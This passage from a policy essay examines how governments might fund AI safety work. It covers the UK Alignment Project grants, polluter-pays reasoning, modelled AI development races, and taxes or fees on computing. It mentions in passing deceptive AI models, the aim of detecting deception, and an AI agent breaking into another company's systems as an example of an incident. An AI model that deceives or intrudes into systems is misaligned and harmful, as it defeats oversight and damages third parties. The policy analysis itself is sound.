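A government can also pay people who do need the money. The Alignment Project, led by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), is one of the clearest examples. It began in July 2025 with more than £15 million and grew to £27 million, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101, worked with those applicants to improve their plans and budgets, and chose 60 after expert review.

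The projects vary widely. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how to design rules and incentives for AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are working on a training method with more predictable results.

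These recipients look more like Howell's energy firms than Anthropic does. A university team may be unable to start without a grant, and judging by the number of rejected applications, many other researchers would probably do alignment work if paid. Some of the rejected proposals were probably weak, and some of the winners might have found money elsewhere. Still, the whole project cost about $36 million at $1.33 to the pound, less than a quarter of what the 25 percent credit in the example above would cost the Treasury each year for a single developer.

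However, outside researchers lack full access to AI models, and money alone does not buy it. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* says that grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and that recipients could also receive cloud computing and credits for using AI models through a developer's programming interface. With such an interface, a researcher can send a model questions and study its answers, but usually cannot inspect its weights or change how the developer trains it. The institute offers its own staff "priority access to top models" but doesn't list this among the benefits for grant recipients.

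This limits some projects more than others. Bergemann and Morris can do much of their work with mathematics. Testing whether a new training method prevents deception in a frontier model requires training one, which would cost far more than a £1 million grant. Researchers can use smaller, openly available models, but the results may not hold for the most capable systems.

The project also depends partly on money from the companies it might otherwise bypass. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and other supporters include Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. Their contributions show that developers will sometimes pay for safety research without a tax credit, though the amounts are small compared with their revenue. This funding could also make grant recipients reluctant to criticize the companies. AISI initially promised another round in the summer, but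 a similar program is unlikely in 2026, according to the project's website, so researchers cannot count on this money from year to year.

The advocacy group's credit would exclude outside researchers, because Haykel limits it to developers of frontier models. Universities and nonprofits generally pay no income tax, so they would need grants in any case. But small companies that sell safety tests or monitoring tools could use a refundable credit, and the British evidence suggests some of them would respond strongly.

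Congress could also use a credit to give outside researchers the access they lack. A developer would earn the credit by providing computing power, or supervised access to a model's weights, to researchers chosen by an agency such as CAISI. The researchers could confirm what they had received, which would make the claim easier to audit than the developer's account of its own safety work. The agency would have to choose the researchers because a developer might prefer ones who were unlikely to find anything embarrassing.

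## Subsidizing the companies that create the risk

Unlike a university with a grant to study deceptive AI models, a frontier developer that claims a safety credit built the models that create the risk, and it keeps building more capable ones while it collects the money. Drug incentives rarely raise this problem because drug companies seldom cause the diseases they are paid to treat.

Antibiotics are a partial exception. Each use of an antibiotic gives resistant bacteria an advantage, so the companies that sell these drugs contribute to the resistance that makes new ones necessary. Doctors, patients and farmers share the responsibility, and most of the harm comes from using a product that also saves lives. England's health service pays a fixed annual fee for some new antibiotics, regardless of how many doses its doctors prescribe. This rewards a company for supplying a drug the public needs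 without giving it a reason to sell as much as possible.

### A charge and a payment for the same reduction

Pollution economics offers a closer comparison than medicine. Suppose a factory emits 100 units of smoke. The first unit costs almost nothing to eliminate, and the cost rises by the same amount with each further unit, reaching 10 at the 40th. The government can either charge the factory 10 for every unit it emits or pay it 10 for every unit it avoids. In both cases the factory gains by eliminating any unit that costs less than 10, so it cuts its emissions to 60 and spends 200 on cleanup.

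| | Charge of 10 per unit emitted | Payment of 10 per unit avoided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emissions | 60 | 60 |
| Cost of cleanup | 200 | 200 |
| Money between factory and government | Factory pays 600 | Factory receives 400 |
| Change in the factory's profit | −800 | +200 |

The factory is 1,000 better off with the payment than with the charge, as if the government had given it 100 one-unit emission rights worth 10 each and then bought 40 back.

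Baumol and Oates (1988), in *Taxes versus subsidies*, compare a polluter's request for a subsidy to a robber asking victims to finance "the costs of his going straight". They accept that some polluters have a fair claim, such as the owner of a factory that was built far from any town but is now surrounded by houses. A frontier AI developer would struggle to make that argument, since it chooses to build each new model after the warnings about its risks.

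### How a payment can enlarge the harm

The payment also attracts new factories, because it makes each one 200 more profitable. Ten such factories would emit 1,000 units without any policy and 600 with either policy. But if the payment leads seven more to open, the 17 factories will emit 1,020 units, more than with no policy. The charge reduces the number of factories, because any factory that was making a profit of less than 800 will eventually close.

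Subsidies for reducing pollution can increase total emissions. In *When subsidies for pollution abatement increase total emissions*, Kohn credits Baumol and Oates with recognizing this first and explains how it happens in an industry that can reduce pollution only by producing less. Each firm cuts its output to collect the subsidy, and the subsidy lowers its average cost. New firms enter until competition has removed the extra profit. By then the product is cheaper than it was at the start, so customers buy more of it and total emissions rise.

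Total emissions can still fall if firms have technology that reduces pollution per unit of output, or if newcomers drive up the cost of something scarce, such as good managers. Both conditions hold to some extent in AI. Safety research aims to make a given model less dangerous, and a new frontier developer would need chips and researchers that are already scarce. The proposed 25 percent credit is also unlikely to persuade a company to start training frontier models. For a developer that spends 5 percent of its research budget on safety, the credit is worth less than 2 percent of that budget.

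Existing companies can also expand. Fullerton and Mohr (2002), in *Suggested Subsidies Are Sub-optimal Unless Combined with an Output Tax*, examine a model of toxic waste in which firms either pay for legal disposal or dump illegally. Dumping does 8.5 times as much damage per barrel, so subsidizing legal disposal makes sense. But the amount of waste a firm produces depends on what disposal costs it:

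waste = 30 / price of disposal

A firm that disposes of its waste legally produces one unit at the full price of 30, and two if the government pays half. Fullerton and Mohr found that adding a tax on the firms' output more than tripled the welfare gain from the subsidy alone. The subsidy moves firms to the safer method, and the tax keeps the lower price from leading them to produce more.

### Polluter pays, and an exception for research

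Governments have a long-standing rule against paying polluters, known as the polluter-pays principle. *The Polluter-Pays Principle as It Relates to International Trade* (OECD, 2002) traces it to a recommendation that the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, adopted in 1972. Under it, polluters bear the cost of the measures that public authorities require to keep the environment in an acceptable state, and the prices of their products reflect that cost.

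In its original, narrow form, the principle would make the factory pay the 200 for its own cleanup. Broader versions also make it pay for the damage from the 60 units it still emits. A government that pays the factory 400 violates both the narrow and the broader versions. A polluter that pays must still obey the limits that the authorities set.

However, one of the principle's exceptions covers the development of new pollution control technology. A credit for inventing a way to detect deception in AI models would fit this exception well, but a credit for running established tests before a release would not, because those tests are an ordinary cost of selling the product safely. Excluding established tests conflicts with the need for clear definitions, since they are some of the easiest safety work to audit.

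The exception has a sound economic basis. Unlike a smoke filter, which cleans only one factory's chimney, a safety technique can reduce the risk from every developer that adopts it. The public may therefore gain from paying for the technique even if the company that invents it also creates some of the risk. This argument is strongest when the company has to share what it finds.

### Why safer development may lead to faster development

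Developers may respond to better safety by taking more risk, as a driver with better brakes may drive faster. Economists call this offsetting behavior. Gan models this behavior among three developers racing through a "takeoff period", which begins with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

Each developer divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. The starting shares are 50, 5 and 45 percent. At that pace the takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. The danger at any moment is

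danger = (h + k × v) × e^(−S)

Here h is the danger from models in use at the current capability, k is the danger of each further step in capability, and v is the speed of progress. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both kinds of danger. A year of safety research at the 5 percent share multiplies all later danger by about 0.36.

Slowing down gives safety knowledge more time to build up. But a developer that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, and it counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. It therefore accepts another month of delay only if that month reduces the total danger by at least

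N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's lead improves a developer's odds of winning the market, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With three developers, r at 0.25 percent, κ at 7.5 percent and π at one half, the threshold for a worthwhile delay is about 8.3 percent. If one rule bound all three developers, none would fall behind by delaying, and the threshold would drop to 0.25 percent.

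With more safety research, a month of delay removes less danger. The benefit of delay then falls below the threshold sooner, so the developers speed up. Gan calculated this effect by imposing higher safety shares on all three developers.

| Computing power for safety | Capability research in the race | Catastrophe risk in the race | Catastrophe risk under a common rule on speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
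| 5% | 50% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

By the model's equations, a 25 percent safety share would have cut the risk to about 46 percent if the developers had kept capability research at 50 percent of their computing power. Faster racing therefore undoes about a quarter of the reduction in risk.

The pattern is similar when safety research becomes more productive instead of larger. If each month of safety research yielded 25 percent more knowledge, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent at the original pace of development. But the developers respond by raising capability research to 61 percent of their computing power, so the risk falls only to 66 percent. Across the improvements that Gan tested, faster racing cancelled between 26 and 34 percent of the reduction in risk.

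So at least two-thirds of the benefit remains, and safety research is still well worth having. The offset doesn't depend on who does the research. A breakthrough at a university would also make developers more willing to speed up, so giving the money to outsiders would answer the fairness objection but wouldn't remove the offset.

A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, examines the case where developers cannot speed up. Gan keeps every advance in capability on its original date and takes the extra safety computing from customers, most of it early in the takeoff. The risk falls from 75 to 51 percent, and customers lose services worth 11.5 percent of what they would have received during the takeoff. A regulator that fixes the dates keeps the whole reduction in risk. The 51 percent is not directly comparable with the 53.6 percent in the table, because the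 safety work follows a different schedule.

Gan doesn't model a tax credit, and a realistic one would lower the risk much less than a fivefold increase in safety research would. In Gan's equations, a credit that raised the safety share by a third, from 5 to 6.7 percent, would lower the risk from 75 to about 71 percent before the developers responded. A rule that delayed all three developers by no more than 12 months, without raising the safety share, would lower it to 47 percent.

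The risk in the race also rises with the number of developers, from 53 percent with two to 81 percent with four. If a subsidy did bring in one more frontier developer, the harm could outweigh the benefit of the research the subsidy paid for.

All these percentages are illustrations, not estimates. The 75 percent risk comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 percent. The model probably exaggerates the speed-up, because its developers gain nothing from serving customers during the takeoff. With a 25 percent safety share, they put all the rest into capability research, whereas a real developer needs customers' money to pay for its chips. The mechanism is more credible than the numbers, because it requires only that developers sometimes hold back for fear of an accident.

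### Evidence from a game

An experiment suggests that rivals can influence the choice between safe and unsafe development more than the size of the danger does. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants to race each other. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices also raised the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

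The researchers had expected players to be more careful when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60, but found no significant difference. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and tended to choose it more when they were behind. These findings come from an unplanned analysis of 338 participants, and a short game is a weak guide to how a company's board behaves. Still, they suggest a problem for both taxes and subsidies, which change what risk costs a developer. A developer that fears falling behind may not respond much to that cost.

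### When cheaper computing lowers safety

A safety credit is meant to make only safety research cheaper. If developers relabel other work, it becomes a subsidy for computing in general. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, studied what cheaper computing does to safety when developers compete. In their model, a developer buys computing power and splits it between performance and safety:

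performance: p = B × X_p^β

safety: s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

X_p and X_s are the amounts of computing the developer uses for performance and safety, and A and B set how productive that computing is. The exponents α and β set how quickly safety and performance improve with more computing, and θ sets how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance rises. The odds that the developer does not cause a disaster are s, so s = 9 means a 90 percent chance of avoiding one.

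Suppose computing becomes so cheap that a developer uses four times as much for both purposes. The odds of safety change by a factor of 4^(α − θβ). If α, β and θ are all 0.5, the odds rise by about 41 percent. If θ is 2 instead, the odds halve, and a developer that had a 90 percent chance of safety would have an 82 percent chance, even though it had quadrupled its safety computing.

Jensen and colleagues found that, when developers are identical, cheaper computing lowers safety if θ is greater than α/β and raises it if θ is smaller. Nobody has measured θ for catastrophic risks. If it is high, a safety credit that developers claim for ordinary computing could lower safety, and so could the change to the general research credit that OpenAI has requested. A credit for safety computing alone should do better because it also changes how developers divide their computing between safety and other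 work, but Jensen and colleagues do not model one.

They also looked at subsidizing one developer and not its rival. A very large subsidy could make a disaster extremely unlikely, because the rival could no longer compete and the favored developer could concentrate on safety. A smaller subsidy could make a disaster more likely by pushing the rival to cut corners. Even helping the more safety-conscious developer could increase the risk for this reason, unless the two held very different views of how hard safety is to achieve.

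Governments are unlikely to choose a single winner, but a nonrefundable tax credit would unintentionally favor profitable developers over loss-making ones.

Like Gan's figures, these results are illustrative calculations. Jensen and colleagues solved their model for many combinations of assumed values. They did not estimate any of these values from developers' behavior or prove that the patterns always hold.

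### The case for paying anyway

Arbel's main reply is that Congress may pass a subsidy when it would reject a tax, and that a subsidy that achieves something is better than a tax that never becomes law. Pollution economists have made the same argument. Kohn cites earlier work in which the economist Stuart Mestelman treats subsidies as a second-best policy for places where taxing the harm "is not politically viable".

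The argument is reasonable, but it is less decisive than it was in April 2026, when Arbel wrote that there was little support for mandates. Congress now has several proposals to regulate frontier models, and some members want to tax AI. LPE Project discusses a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would take part of AI companies' equity for a public fund. Such a tax redistributes wealth but doesn't charge companies for the risk they create, because a careful company and a reckless one of the same value would owe the same amount.

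Arbel also counts not slowing development as an advantage of tax credits. That holds if speed adds little to the risk, because the public then gets more safety without slower progress. In Gan's model, however, speed is a large part of the problem, and a credit does not reduce it.

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) offers a more theoretical reply. Its model also has developers choosing between safe and unsafe work. If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, the choice that benefits a developer harms society only when the risk of disaster is between about 33 and 78 percent. Above that range, developers choose safety anyway. Below it, speed is better for everyone in the model, so punishing unsafe work holds back useful innovation. Rewarding safe work avoids this overregulation and can speed up careful developers.

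This is an advantage of rewards when nobody knows how large the risk is. But a disaster in the model harms only the developer that took the risk. If other people could be hurt too, a risk well below 33 percent may be too high for society, and a penalty that looks like overregulation in the model could be justified. In the model, competitors also give the rewards and punishments, which slows their own development somewhat, so we can infer little from the result about a tax authority.

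Eyal-Cohen and Arbel have the best answer to the objection that their proposal would simply pay polluters, because the 2025 draft that Narotzki reviewed combined the credit with surcharges and recapture. Fullerton and Mohr recommend a similar combination of a subsidy for the safer activity and a charge on the harmful one.

Recapture is a weak deterrent without the surcharges, which the final article's abstract no longer lists. A developer that collects $167 million a year for five years has $835 million to lose. If releasing a model early adds one percentage point to the chance of a failure that triggers recapture, the developer's expected loss is about $8 million, and reaching the market a month sooner could easily be worth more.

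A company that had caused a catastrophe might also have no assets left to recover. An article in Lawfare notes that no developer could cover the damage from a bad enough disaster, and cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. It proposes making frontier developers jointly liable for whatever the responsible company cannot pay. Each developer would then have a reason to watch the others, which neither granting a credit nor taking it back provides.

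### What a charge on AI risk would measure

An ideal charge would equal the harm a developer can expect to cause others. Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much such a charge could reduce risk. If each developer weighed the danger it creates for its rivals as heavily as the danger to itself, but still competed for the market, the risk would fall from 75 to 33 percent. That is a larger improvement than Gan found from a fivefold increase in safety research. The calculation leaves out harm to everyone outside the industry, so a charge that covered the public's losses would be higher and should slow the race further.

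A charge based on a model's risk would be difficult to calculate. If a model had a one in 10,000 chance of causing $16 trillion in damage, the developer would owe $1.6 billion, but if the chance were one in a million, it would owe $16 million. No current test can distinguish these two cases, and the developer would have an incentive to argue for the smaller figure. A subsidy for safety spending avoids this calculation, which is its main practical advantage over a charge.

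Congress could instead charge developers for incidents that have happened, such as an AI agent breaking into another company's systems. Investigators can establish the facts and often the cost. But developers discover many incidents themselves, and a charge would give them a reason to stop looking or to keep quiet. A lower rate for promptly reported incidents would weaken that incentive. The charge would not address catastrophes, because it would come only after the damage.

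Computing power is much easier to measure than risk. The companion paper cites research finding that outsiders can detect and count computing power, and that cloud providers can see whether a customer is training a model or running one. The paper also mentions that the economist Charles Jones has asked whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety research.

A tax on computing would still address only part of the risk. *A Tax on Output of the Polluting Industry Is Not a Tax on Pollution* (Fullerton, Hong and Metcalf, 2001) explains why. A tax on each unit of pollution encourages a factory to use every cheap method of polluting less, while a tax on output only encourages it to produce less. Similarly, two developers with equally large training runs would owe the same computing tax, even if one monitored its model closely and the other did not. Taxing the computing used for safety along with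 everything else could even do harm, because in the model by Jensen and colleagues, more expensive computing lowers safety when θ is small.

Combining a charge on other computing with a credit for safety work would deal with both problems. If a developer with a $10 billion research budget received a safety credit of $167 million, a charge of about 1.8 percent on the $9.5 billion it spends on other research would cover the credit. A dollar of safety research would still cost the developer less than a dollar of capability research. But taxpayers would no longer fund the credit and the industry as a whole would be no richer, which would largely remove the polluter-pays objection.

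Such a small charge would not slow a race in which developers value each month highly. It would also slightly increase the reward for relabelling, from 25 cents on the dollar to almost 27, because developers would avoid the charge on each relabelled dollar as well as earn the credit. Developers could also avoid the charge by moving some training abroad, a problem that Narotzki says the professors acknowledge for their own penalties.

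The government could also spend the revenue on researchers outside the companies. IPS Journal lists AI safety research as a possible use of an AI tax and compares the idea to the US gasoline tax, which funds highways. However, a tax meant to discourage something raises less money as it succeeds. At a tax of 10 per unit, ten factories that cut their emissions from 100 units each to 60 would pay 6,000 instead of 10,000. A safety institute that depended on such a tax would lose funding as the policy worked, which would be a problem unless the remaining danger had fallen as well.

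Congress could raise money for AI safety without first putting a price on risk, as it does for drug regulation. Drug companies pay the FDA fees that help fund its reviews, and the fees depend on the cost of running the system, not the danger of each drug. A similar fee for training frontier models could be based on computing power and set high enough to pay for government evaluators and independent safety research. Because the fee would not be higher for reckless developers, the evaluators would still need the power to delay a dangerous release.
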